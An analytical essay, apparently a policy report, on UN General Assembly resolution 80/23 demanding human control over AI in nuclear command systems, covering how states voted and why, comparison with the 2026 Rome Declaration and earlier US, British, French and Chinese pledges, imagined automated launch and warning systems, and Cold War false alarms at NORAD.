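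The sixth paragraph concerns faults in the technology, and mentions malfunction, intrusion, biases and "hallucinations". People mostly use that last word for false statements that a language model presents as fact, but a trained missile-tracking program could make a comparable mistake by confidently classifying a satellite launch as an attack.

This paragraph is loosely drafted, because it lists automation bias among the technical limitations of AI systems. Automation bias is a failing of the people who use those systems, and better training data would not fix it. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. Its delegate complained that malfunction and intrusion can affect any digital system, and that the wording might suggest an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The second complaint is fair for countries where a person still decides whether to launch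 after a warning. The sponsors could reply that an error can be dangerous without directly causing an incident, as the fifth paragraph explains.

Only one paragraph of the preamble covers AI's possible benefits, and those are limited to disarmament. AI might, for example, help inspectors verify that a country has dismantled its warheads. The paragraph leaves out the possibility that AI might make existing nuclear forces safer, and several governments gave this omission as their reason for not voting in favour.

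### The four operative paragraphs

In the first paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. "Demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly uses, though it does not make a resolution binding. The demand covers whole systems, not just the launch decision, and "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology" means that it covers older rule-based systems too.

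The standard those systems must meet is much less clear. Oversight can mean as little as having a human on the loop, while control normally means more. The Assembly asked for both, which ruled out a system that people merely watch, but it did not specify how much time or information those people need. Switzerland's delegate said the text failed to deal with what is special about human control of nuclear weapons.

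In the second paragraph, which is the most specific, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to adopt and publish policies promising that systems with AI will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant international forums about these measures and how they carry them out.

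Several words in this paragraph matter a good deal:

- **"Nuclear-weapon States"** is the NPT's term for the five states it recognises. On a strict reading, the Assembly made this request only of them and not of India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.
- **"Operationalizing"** means turning a promise into procedures, training and technical safeguards. A one-sentence declaration would not be enough.
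- **"Initiate"** is an odd choice. A satellite that detects missiles and sets off an emergency conference has arguably initiated a decision, even though a president makes it. The drafters can hardly have meant to forbid automatic alarms, so they probably meant that a machine must not start the use of nuclear weapons by itself.
- **"Voluntarily"** and **"without prejudice to national security"** allow a government to decide for itself how much to tell others.

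In the third paragraph, the Assembly stressed an "urgent need" for "common understandings, confidence-building measures and other appropriate measures" to keep human control. Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information or notifying a rival in advance, make a state's behaviour easier to predict. The Assembly did not call for a treaty, although "other appropriate measures" is broad enough to include one. It left the work to existing bodies, including meetings of the parties to relevant treaties.

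The fourth paragraph just puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in the autumn of 2026.

### How states voted

The First Committee approved the draft at its 22nd meeting, on 31 October 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. This date comes from the UN's official list and matches the one on France's statement explaining its vote. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* incorrectly dates the vote to 6 November.

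The committee also voted separately on the preamble's paragraph about technical faults, which passed by 94 to 8 with 47 abstentions, and on the fourth operative paragraph, which passed by 101 to 7 with 43 abstentions. These totals slightly understate support for both paragraphs because some delegations did not take part in the separate votes, and they are less informative than the votes of the nuclear-armed states.

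| State | Preamble on technical faults | Return to the agenda in 2026 | Whole text, First Committee | Whole text, Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
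| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

Argentina and Burundi also voted against the resolution. The Central African Republic joined them in voting against it in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

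Alliances with the United States explain many of the abstentions. In the committee, all 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own abstained, and so did Japan and South Korea. In the European Union, the four members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour, France voted against, and the other 22 abstained. The 29 NATO governments are unlikely to have reached the same view of AI independently. Australia also relies on American nuclear protection but voted in favour, so an ally could support the resolution.

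Still, far fewer states opposed resolution 80/23 than opposed the TPNW. On 1 December, 45 states voted against a resolution supporting that treaty, five times as many as voted against 80/23. Japan, for example, voted against the TPNW resolution but abstained on 80/23.

### Why the United States, Britain and France voted no

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives the three governments' joint explanation. Their only stated reason was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 pledge to keep people involved in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

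A government that expects AI to make its forces safer has a reasonable case for not endorsing a resolution that treats AI in nuclear command only as a danger. If it wanted to install software meant to help officers recognise false alarms, critics could quote two paragraphs of warnings from the resolution, and supporters would find nothing in it to quote in reply.

UN rules don't let sponsors explain their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico's answer has to come from the draft's wording and the speech that introduced it. The first two operative paragraphs are written on the assumption that some nuclear command systems will include AI, and they ask that people remain in control of those systems. The draft does not forbid AI in nuclear command. Mexico had also changed the text during the consultations, and Switzerland praised it for making the text better balanced.

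The lack of a paragraph on benefits is a weak explanation for the three governments' votes against the resolution. Australia and Japan made the same complaint, but Australia voted in favour and Japan abstained. The three governments also voted against discussing the subject again in 2026, when they could have asked for that paragraph.

Other US statements help to explain its vote. On 3 November the US delegate told the committee that disarmament was not suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The delegate blamed Russia and China and asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every second or third year. The Trump administration also opposes UN rules on AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over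 AI".

France and Britain did not oppose that other resolution, so hostility to UN work on AI can't explain their votes on 80/23. They more likely objected to the General Assembly making demands about their nuclear forces. In the joint statement, they and the United States also rejected several resolutions unrelated to AI, partly because they considered those resolutions incompatible with their security.

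The joint statement also shows that the Trump administration stood by the 2022 pledge in October 2025. The preamble of 80/23 attributes that pledge only to France and Britain, and the sponsors did not change this before the Assembly voted a month later. By then, doubt about whether the new administration agreed could not have been the reason for leaving out the United States.

### Russia's objections

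Russia gave a fuller explanation than the Western governments. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate makes three main arguments.

Russia first argued that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider balance of forces. This objection is serious because a government usually automates its response out of fear that an enemy could destroy its leaders or missiles before anyone can react. If AI helps that enemy find mobile launchers or guide conventional missiles, the fear will grow, and a rule about command systems will not reduce it. The sponsors left those threats out of the resolution, but they could ask for one safeguard without solving the whole problem. Governments have often dealt with nuclear risks one at a time. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, long before they agreed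 to any limits on their arsenals.

The second argument was that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in these discussions, because the subject is extremely sensitive. These states know far more than anyone else about their own systems, and details about command networks could help an attacker. The resolution allows for this sensitivity by asking only for voluntary reports that do not endanger national security. Other countries also have a claim to be heard, because a nuclear war would kill their people too. By then, discussions among nuclear-armed states had produced only a joint pledge by three of them in 2022 and one sentence agreed by the United States and China in 2024, and Russia had joined neither.

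Russia's best argument was that the resolution was premature. Governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so each can interpret a commitment in its own way, and rivals might wrongly trust a government or unfairly accuse it of breaking its word. The lack of an agreed definition of AI barely weakens the Assembly's main demand, which covers all command systems whether or not they use AI, but the lack of one for human control is a real weakness. Switzerland raised a similar concern even though it supported the text.

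Mexico's answer to this is in the third paragraph, where the Assembly asks states to develop common understandings. Mexico's delegate also argued that the Assembly had to start dealing with the problem because waiting would increase the risk of a catastrophe. Governments probably can't agree on definitions without discussing them, and Russia voted against putting the subject on the agenda again. Russia could still hold the discussion elsewhere, but it did not propose a time or place.

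Israel did not mention the draft in its speeches on nuclear resolutions on 30 October and 3 November, and neither did North Korea in its speech on 30 October. Most of North Korea's speech defended its right to have nuclear weapons, and its delegate said no resolution in the committee should question that right. That position would be a reason to reject almost any demand about how it commands those weapons.

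### Why India, China and Pakistan abstained

India agreed with part of Russia's argument but was much friendlier to the resolution. Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command was a very complex subject that needed more deliberation, including on concepts that states understand differently. He added that AI could improve nuclear command systems and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized".

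The remark about stigma is more convincing as a political warning than as a description of the resolution. The sponsors did not condemn AI, but a text mostly about dangers could still make it harder for a government to defend a useful system at home. India called for more deliberation but abstained on the paragraph that provided for it. It may have wanted the talks held elsewhere. On nuclear disarmament, for example, it usually prefers the Conference on Disarmament, where it can block a decision.

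China had good reason to like part of the resolution, since the preamble takes note of its 2024 statement with the United States and urges other governments to make similar ones. The second paragraph was probably harder for it to accept, because asking every nuclear-weapon state to publish its policies and explain how it carries them out comes close to setting a uniform transparency standard, even with the exceptions for secrecy. China's delegate objected to such standards on 30 October, when he explained its vote on a Japanese nuclear resolution, and said that countries should take transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions.

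China does not object to international rules on military AI in general. Its ambassador told the committee that such rules could build trust, protect strategic stability and help to prevent an arms race (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). He called for prudence, putting people first and multilateral decisions. By abstaining, China avoided opposing a principle it had accepted a year earlier, and also avoided agreeing to explain how its command system works.

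Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to support any paragraph of the resolution that was voted on separately. It voted for the one on technical faults, which drew the most abstentions. In its general statement to the committee, Pakistan had warned that "AI risks accelerating decision-making beyond human control" unless states set limits. It apparently agreed with the sponsors about the dangers, but it preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where, unlike in the General Assembly, it could veto a rule it considered unfair.

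### Japan and the other allies

Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Its delegate called the topic important, said Japan "highly values" Mexico's efforts to involve governments with different views, and said Japan would like to continue the discussion with Mexico in a realistic and pragmatic way.

Japan's votes match what it said. Japan, Belgium and Canada all abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted to put the subject on the 2026 agenda. They disagreed with the United States about whether the Assembly should discuss the matter again, but did not support a text that their main ally opposed. Japan faces a further difficulty because it has experienced nuclear attack and also relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, so its governments tend to look for positions that the United States can accept.

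Australia, a US ally, supported the resolution, although its delegate wished the sponsors had written more about opportunities. The delegate called the resolution an "important demand signal" about human control and welcomed its request for openness about nuclear doctrines.

South Korea took a harder line than other allies. It abstained on resolution 80/23 as a whole but joined the United States and Russia in voting against the paragraph on technical faults. This was surprising because South Korea and the Netherlands had led the Assembly's other work on military AI. The Netherlands also abstained on the resolution.

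### The wider resolutions on military AI

That other work began with resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. It covers military AI broadly, from intelligence analysis to logistics, but concentrates on uses other than autonomous weapons, which diplomats were already discussing in Geneva. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on governments' views of the opportunities and dangers.

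The Assembly adopted the follow-up, resolution 80/58, on the same day as 80/23. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Israel and Burundi joining Russia and North Korea in opposition. The Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for new rules and possible next steps.

The United States described even this informal exchange of views as a risk. It argued that the resolution could be a first step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and American soldiers, which would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation. The argument makes more sense as a worry about later steps, since an informal exchange has no power to do any of this but disarmament talks often begin with non-binding meetings. The American delegate said the United States would still discuss military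 AI with other countries outside the UN.

The exchange took place in June 2026. Governments could compare positions there, but the Assembly had not authorised them to negotiate an agreement. It covered military AI as a whole, so nuclear command was at most one topic among many.

In December 2025, France, Britain and China neither opposed 80/58 nor abstained on it. India voted in favour, though India (2025) records that it abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. These governments were willing to discuss military AI at the UN, but they were much more cautious in the Assembly's other vote that month, which concerned their nuclear weapons.

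### What supporters wanted from the next version

The fourth paragraph of resolution 80/23 gave governments an opportunity to propose a new text in the autumn of 2026 but did not require them to. Several supporters had already explained in 2025 how they would improve the resolution.

Switzerland wanted more concrete plans for follow-up work and a clearer account of how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Australia encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states, which it considered essential to any further discussion. Iran said the resolution upheld "meaningful human control", a phrase the sponsors had not used, and hoped future versions would reflect Iran's proposals. Egypt wanted the Assembly to look at AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons, which would presumably include their design and maintenance as well as the systems that command them.

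These requests are hard to satisfy together. A paragraph on how AI could make nuclear forces safer might win over Japan and some of the 29 NATO members that abstained. It would also remove the only specific objection that the United States, Britain and France raised. But Egypt already thought Mexico had conceded too much and gained nothing in return, and governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons may not want the Assembly to recommend better ways of managing them.

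Zimbabwe (2025) put that last concern most clearly, explaining that a vote for 80/23 gave nobody permission to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It saw the text as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminate the weapons. The sponsors had tried to meet this concern by writing "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each of the first three operative paragraphs. That wording let opponents of nuclear weapons vote for a rule on nuclear command without accepting that anyone should keep the weapons.

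### The 2026 treaty conferences

The Assembly had also asked states to discuss human control at meetings of the parties to relevant treaties. Both main nuclear weapons treaties had review conferences in 2026, the NPT in the spring and the TPNW at the end of the year.

The NPT conference had one advantage over the General Assembly for discussing the subject, because the five nuclear-weapon states take part as parties with disarmament obligations. But it works by consensus, so each of them can block a final document. Disputes over other subjects had prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. Even an agreed document would not represent the views of the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

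Governments could still put their own positions on record at the NPT conference, and the United States and France restated their promises of human control in their national reports. This was part of what the General Assembly had recommended in the second paragraph of resolution 80/23, which urged nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and inform relevant forums. Both countries had voted against the resolution. Nuclear-weapon states had long reported to NPT conferences, and the promise dated from 2022, so little of this can be credited to the resolution.

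Their promises to keep a human in the loop also leave out the "implementation mechanisms" that the Assembly asked governments to describe, such as who checks a computer's assessment, how officers learn to question it and what happens if it fails.

The TPNW's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, all of which have promised never to possess nuclear weapons. They have no nuclear forces to command, so anything they say about human control is a demand on other countries. Nuclear-armed states have refused to attend their meetings and say that the treaty does not bind them.

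The TPNW does not mention AI. Its preamble refers to the risk of a nuclear detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design", which would cover a launch caused by faulty software, but the treaty addresses that risk by eliminating the weapons. Most of its parties would regard a rule on human control as a temporary precaution at best, and the sponsors of resolution 80/23 also presented it that way.

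The treaty may nevertheless already restrict some work on AI. Article 1 forbids the parties to assist anyone, in any way, with an activity that the treaty prohibits, such as possessing nuclear weapons or threatening to use them. Article 5 requires each party to prevent such activities by people under its jurisdiction. If a company in Austria or Ireland wrote software for another country's nuclear command system, its own government would arguably have to stop it, no matter how careful the work was or how much control the software left to people.

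## Where does the declaration go further than governments, and where does it not?

The Rome participants asked for a treaty, longer decision times and duties for AI companies, none of which the United States, Britain, France or China had offered in their statements on human control. But the participants' rule about launch decisions is narrower than the three Western governments' 2022 pledge and, taken alone, would allow some systems that break it.

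The table compares the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration with three official texts: the 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States; the White House version of the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024; and UN General Assembly resolution 80/23.

| | Rome Declaration (2026) | US–British–French paper (2022) | US–China statement (2024) | Resolution 80/23 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
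| Steps of the launch chain | The final decision to launch; also "reckless" use of AI in command, control and launch systems | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision | The decision to use nuclear weapons | All command, control and communications systems |
| Verb | "Should never" (launch), "call for" (treaty), "must" (fail-safe reviews) | "Will maintain" | "Affirmed the need to maintain" | "Demands" (human control), "urges" (published policies) |
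| Legal form sought | Treaty | Political pledge | Political pledge | National policies, confidence-building and "other appropriate measures" |
| States addressed | All states for the treaty; nuclear-armed states for most other nuclear demands | The three authors | The United States and China | Any state with nuclear weapons for the demand; "nuclear-weapon States" for the policies |
| Verification | For arms limits, disarmament and an AI slowdown; none for the treaty on nuclear command | For arms control and disarmament; none for the pledge on human control | None | Voluntary reports |
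| Alert levels and launch on warning | Lower alert levels, extend decision time, move away from launch on warning | Nothing on alert levels; leaders get "sufficient time" | Nothing | No request; the preamble mentions shortened response times |
| Cyber attacks | Prevent them against nuclear command; review forces for weaknesses to AI | Nothing specific | Nothing | No request; the preamble mentions intrusion |
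| Disarmament | Negotiate elimination within an agreed time frame | Reduce stockpiles through reciprocal agreements; elimination as an ultimate aim | Nothing | Elimination as the only guarantee; no new request |
| Duties on AI developers | Publish models' principles, accept liability, keep the means to halt self-improving AI | None | None | None |

A stronger verb doesn't necessarily make a text matter more. "Demands" is the strongest, but RSIS points out that no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, so its supporters were making demands about other countries' weapons. "Will maintain" sounds milder but matters more, because the three governments were describing what they would do with their own forces.

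Such general wording is easier to compare when applied to specific systems. The four below are imaginary, though militaries have shown interest in parts of some of them.

### A machine that launches by itself

Suppose a country's computer classifies readings from satellites, radars and ground sensors as a nuclear attack and fires the country's missiles. Nobody approves the launch or has a chance to stop it.

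All four texts rule out a system in which a computer makes the launch decision with no person involved. The Rome participants said a machine should never make the final decision, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of it. The 2022 pledge requires people to help inform and execute the decision, and the General Assembly demanded control and oversight that such a system lacks. All four apply whether the computer uses a trained model or follows fixed rules. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the 2024 sentence as being about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, but the sentence itself is not limited to AI.

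The case is harder if a president switches the machine on during a crisis. Suppose he instructs it to fire if it detects nuclear explosions at home and loses contact with the capital, and it fires two days later. The government could argue that the president made the final decision when he switched the machine on, and that the machine merely carried it out.

The better reading is that the machine made the final decision, since it made the last judgement the launch depended on, which was whether an attack had happened. But the opposite reading is still possible, because the participants did not say how close to the launch a human decision has to be. The 2024 sentence is slightly harder to read that way, because "maintain human control over the decision" suggests that a person can still change the decision, which a president who died in the first explosion could not do.

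The 2022 pledge leaves almost no room for automation, since it requires people to take part in carrying out the order too. The declaration's launch sentence would probably permit Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, because in most accounts duty officers launch the command rockets, so a person makes the last decision. But the missiles then take off even if their own crews are dead, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge's promise of human involvement in every critical action that executes a decision.

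### Software that judges a warning

Suppose a trained program combines satellite and radar data and classifies an object as an incoming missile with 97 per cent confidence. The president learns of this with seven minutes left to decide.

Militaries are much more interested in this kind of system than in a machine that launches by itself. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech its director, Daryl Kimball, prepared for the Rome assembly, quotes a US government commission's 2021 prediction that AI would help to "automate some of the intermediate stages of the decision process". The commission looked at both conventional and nuclear operations. Kimball also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help to interpret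 "vast data streams". Those streams could be intelligence reports rather than missile warnings, so the remark does not establish that such a system is already in use.

The declaration's launch sentence permits the program, because the president still makes the decision, even if he has no time to question the program. The 2024 sentence probably permits it too, but it is a little stricter because it calls for human control of the decision, which a president with no time to question the program may not have. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly read the 2024 sentence this strictly, and both would have reason not to.

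The 2022 pledge allows the program if officers compare its result with an independent sensor and can reject it, because people are then involved in informing the president's decision. A system that sends its result straight to the president breaks the pledge. In the same paper, the three governments also promised their leaders "sufficient time", so they would struggle to justify giving the president less time because the software is faster.

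The preamble of resolution 80/23 describes this danger better than any of the other texts, but the General Assembly's demand is less precise. A government could say it had kept "human control and oversight" if officers supervised the program and had the power to override it, however little time they had to do so.

The treaty that the Rome participants want might restrict the program, depending on whether warning sensors count as part of "command, control, and launch systems" and whether the state had been reckless. The participants addressed the seven minutes more clearly than the program, asking states outright to extend decision time.

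### Software that ranks the options

Suppose the president believes a warning of attack and asks what he can do. A program compares the prepared war plans, predicts how the enemy would respond to each, and ranks one first. Kimball says some advocates of AI think automation could help commanders, "up to and including the president", select options. He objects that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions.

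The declaration's launch sentence and the 2024 statement both permit a program that gives the president a list of plans, because the president can still choose the second plan on the list or none of them. Neither text covers how the program makes the list, even if it leaves out the option of waiting.

Ranking the plans clearly helps inform the decision, so the 2022 pledge applies. Planners would satisfy it if they understood why the program ranked one strike above another and could change the ranking. If they just forward a list they can't explain, it is less clear that they satisfy the pledge, which requires both human involvement and human control. They are involved, but it is doubtful that they have control.

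In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to promise that AI systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A program that ranks plans at the president's request does not initiate a decision. But suppose it also watches an enemy's forces and recommends a first strike that nobody had been considering. The declaration's launch sentence would permit this, because the president would still decide. A government that had adopted the policy the Assembly asked for would struggle to explain why the program had not initiated the decision.

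The proposed treaty's stated aim of "meaningful human control" is the best argument that it would cover either version. A state could reply that it had not been reckless because it had tested the software thoroughly.

### A weapon that steers itself

In the last example, the president orders a strike and a submarine crew releases an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. The drone spends several days crossing an ocean, out of radio contact, and picks its own route around the enemy's defences. The most similar real weapon is probably Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that President Putin announced in 2018.

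Automated steering alone does not violate any of the four texts. Ballistic missiles have guided themselves for decades, and the governments that wrote the 2022 pledge own many of them, so those governments can't have meant that a person must steer a missile.

The answer changes if the drone can choose a different target when it can't reach the first one, or decide for itself whether to detonate. The declaration's sentence is about the decision to *launch*, which a person made days earlier, so it would allow both. The 2024 sentence is about the decision to *use* nuclear weapons. A drone that decides whether to detonate makes part of that decision itself, and arguably so does one that chooses whom to kill. The participants could have closed this gap by writing "use" instead of "launch".

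The 2022 wording applies most clearly to a drone at sea. Choosing a target and setting off the warhead are critical to executing a decision by any ordinary standard, so people would have to control both. Resolution 80/23 is weaker here than usual because its demand applies to command, control and communications systems, which would cover the drone only if its onboard computer counts as one. The Rome participants' treaty would cover "launch systems", but it is unclear whether that includes a vehicle that has already left the submarine.

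None of the four texts requires that anyone be able to recall the drone, even though over several days the war might end or the president might learn that the original warning was false. A government that took "human control over the decision" seriously would probably want a way to recall it.

### What "reckless" allows and forbids

The word "reckless" makes the proposed treaty weaker than resolution 80/23 in one respect and stronger in another. Neither text would forbid all AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly set a standard for the result, that people remain in control, while the treaty would set a standard for how a state behaves when it builds the system.

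A state might spend ten years testing an automatic warning system against every false alarm on record, find that the system does better than its officers, and remove them. Many lawyers would hesitate to call such a careful state reckless, but it would have broken the Assembly's demand. The participants' aim of "meaningful human control" suggests that they would object too. However, they put this aim in the clause that gives the reason for the ban, so a state could agree with the reason and still insist that the ban covers only reckless integration.

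Another state might buy a warning program in a hurry, train it on poor simulations and connect it to its command centre. If an officer watched the program around the clock and could switch it off, the state could say that it had kept human control and oversight. The Assembly warned about faulty AI in the preamble but set no standard for testing. This is the more likely of the two failures, at least in countries whose leaders would never remove the officers, and the proposed treaty would be the better protection against it.

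In the 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France condemned "Russia's reckless nuclear actions" during its invasion of Ukraine, but they did not define "reckless". Governments readily accuse rivals of recklessness, but none is likely to admit to it. If a treaty neither defined recklessness nor appointed anyone to judge it, each state would decide that its own programs were careful.

### Requests that go beyond the government texts

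The declaration's most obvious addition to the three government texts is an outright request for a treaty on human control of nuclear launch decisions, but the Rome participants were not the first to want a binding rule. In 2025, Pakistan proposed that the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a commitment to human control, and that September an independent commission on military AI recommended a legally binding agreement. In the preamble to resolution 80/23, the General Assembly also recalled a 1978 UN document that includes a request for states to consider ways of preventing nuclear war, "where possible through international agreement".

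Governments were far from a common position. At the NPT review conference in the spring of 2026, proposals that people must keep control of nuclear command, control and communications at first had "unusually broad support", Sethi and Samudra (2026) report. The supporters included the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Cambodia opposed delegating the decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system, a position very close to what the Rome participants wrote two months later. Russia objected to the proposals.

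The first draft of the review conference's final document included wording on human control and on interference with nuclear command systems, but negotiators later dropped both. The conference then failed to agree on any final document, for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The participants in Rome were therefore asking for a binding rule when governments had just failed to adopt a non-binding one.

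None of the three government texts asks for fail-safe reviews, though the United States carried one out in the early 1990s and Congress has since ordered another. The Rome Declaration asks every nuclear state to conduct such a review, with a focus on AI. This fills a gap in the government texts, because a promise that a human will decide is little help if an intruder has fed that person false data.

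Lowering alert levels is a much older idea. In 2000 the parties to the NPT, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that concrete measures were needed to reduce the operational status of nuclear weapons. In 2007 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for all nuclear weapons to be taken off high alert, which the United States, Britain and France voted against. The TPNW goes further than the declaration on this point, because a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to remove its weapons from operational status immediately.

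The participants' contribution was to put this old request to give leaders more time next to their demands on AI. They didn't link the two explicitly, but they warned in the declaration's preamble that AI leaves little time for human judgement, so the connection is easy to see. The General Assembly had identified the same danger in resolution 80/23, but only in the preamble, and it didn't ask anyone to give leaders more time. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints only the resolution's operative paragraphs, so it omits the concern about time.

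The request for more time is probably the most useful part of the declaration that the government texts lack, because it would help even if no one could agree on what "reckless" means. But the United States had already argued against lower alert levels in its 2022 nuclear strategy.

The declaration is broader than its predecessors on cyber attacks. Pakistan had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems, while the participants wanted states to prevent all cyber operations against them. A state that agreed would have to stop its own hackers from probing an enemy's nuclear network, even to gather intelligence. Relations between the United States and China suggest that such an agreement would be hard to reach, because the two governments dispute whether attacks have even happened. In the two accounts of the Lima meeting that Pekingnology reproduces, Biden complained of Chinese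 cyber attacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi's government replied that there was no evidence for such claims.

The duties on AI developers have no counterpart in the three government texts. The 2022 paper mentions businesses only as part of a "broad coalition" for disarmament. Governments had already addressed AI developers elsewhere. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, separate from the one on military AI that September, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean hosts that they would publish plans for handling severe risks. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts systems made only for military use.

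The Rome Declaration includes no such exemption. Read literally, it would require a contractor that made missile-tracking software to publish the principles that guide its model, which might help an adversary fool the software. The participants were probably thinking of chatbots and the companies that make them. The General Assembly was more careful about secrecy, and asked for information about nuclear command systems only "without prejudice to national security".

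The declaration's disarmament requests are its least new. They echo the NPT, and the TPNW already provides for a time-bound plan to destroy the arsenal of any nuclear-armed state that joins. But the requests go well beyond what the five nuclear-weapon states will currently accept. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, those states forced the removal of every passage in the 2026 conference's draft that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" instead.

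### Who has accepted what

No government has accepted the Rome Declaration, so it is a weaker commitment than any of the other three texts. By comparison, 118 states voted for Resolution 80/23. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have joined the TPNW also called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

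Only the 2022 paper and the 2024 statement contain promises by nuclear-armed governments. They cover the United States, Britain, France and China, four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India has separately made a similar promise about the launch decision.

A nuclear-armed state could endorse the declaration's sentence on launch decisions without changing its warning or planning systems. Endorsement would still be progress for Russia or Israel, which have made no such promise to other countries. The United States, Britain and France have already promised more, since their statements also cover informing and executing the decision. If they came to treat a rule about only the final decision as the international standard, they would have an excuse to disregard those broader promises.

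## Is it enough that a human makes the final decision?

If every nuclear-armed state followed the Rome Declaration's rule on launch decisions, no computer could start a nuclear war by itself, but a president could still start one in response to a false computer warning. How well the rule protects against this depends on whether people catch a machine's mistakes in time. The Cold War's false alarms are the best record of how real crews did so. Newer evidence comes from experiments on how people treat advice from AI, and from simulations in which language models play national leaders.

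### What stopped the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Test software had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles. In Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a declassified set of White House papers, Defense Secretary Harold Brown tells President Jimmy Carter that officers noticed a problem within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. A conference of officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

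Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, but other accounts are less so. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the headline of a later Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's version.

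A computer fault at NORAD caused three more false alarms between 28 May and 6 June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some zeros to twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, officers at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, saw two missiles on their display, and soon afterwards 200. They sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

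A Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives three reasons why the officers disbelieved the display. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Technicians then installed software to catch the error. According to Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), the software missed the error when the fault returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

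The most worrying story comes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He told it to Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, whose memoirs the National Security Archive quotes. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he planned to call Carter, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blames the test software of November 1979, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates the call to 3 June 1980, which better fits a call at three in the morning.

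If Gates's account is right, a human would have made the final decision that night, but the president's closest security adviser was ready to recommend retaliation because of a false number. Officers prevented that recommendation by comparing the display with the sensors before the president had to decide anything.

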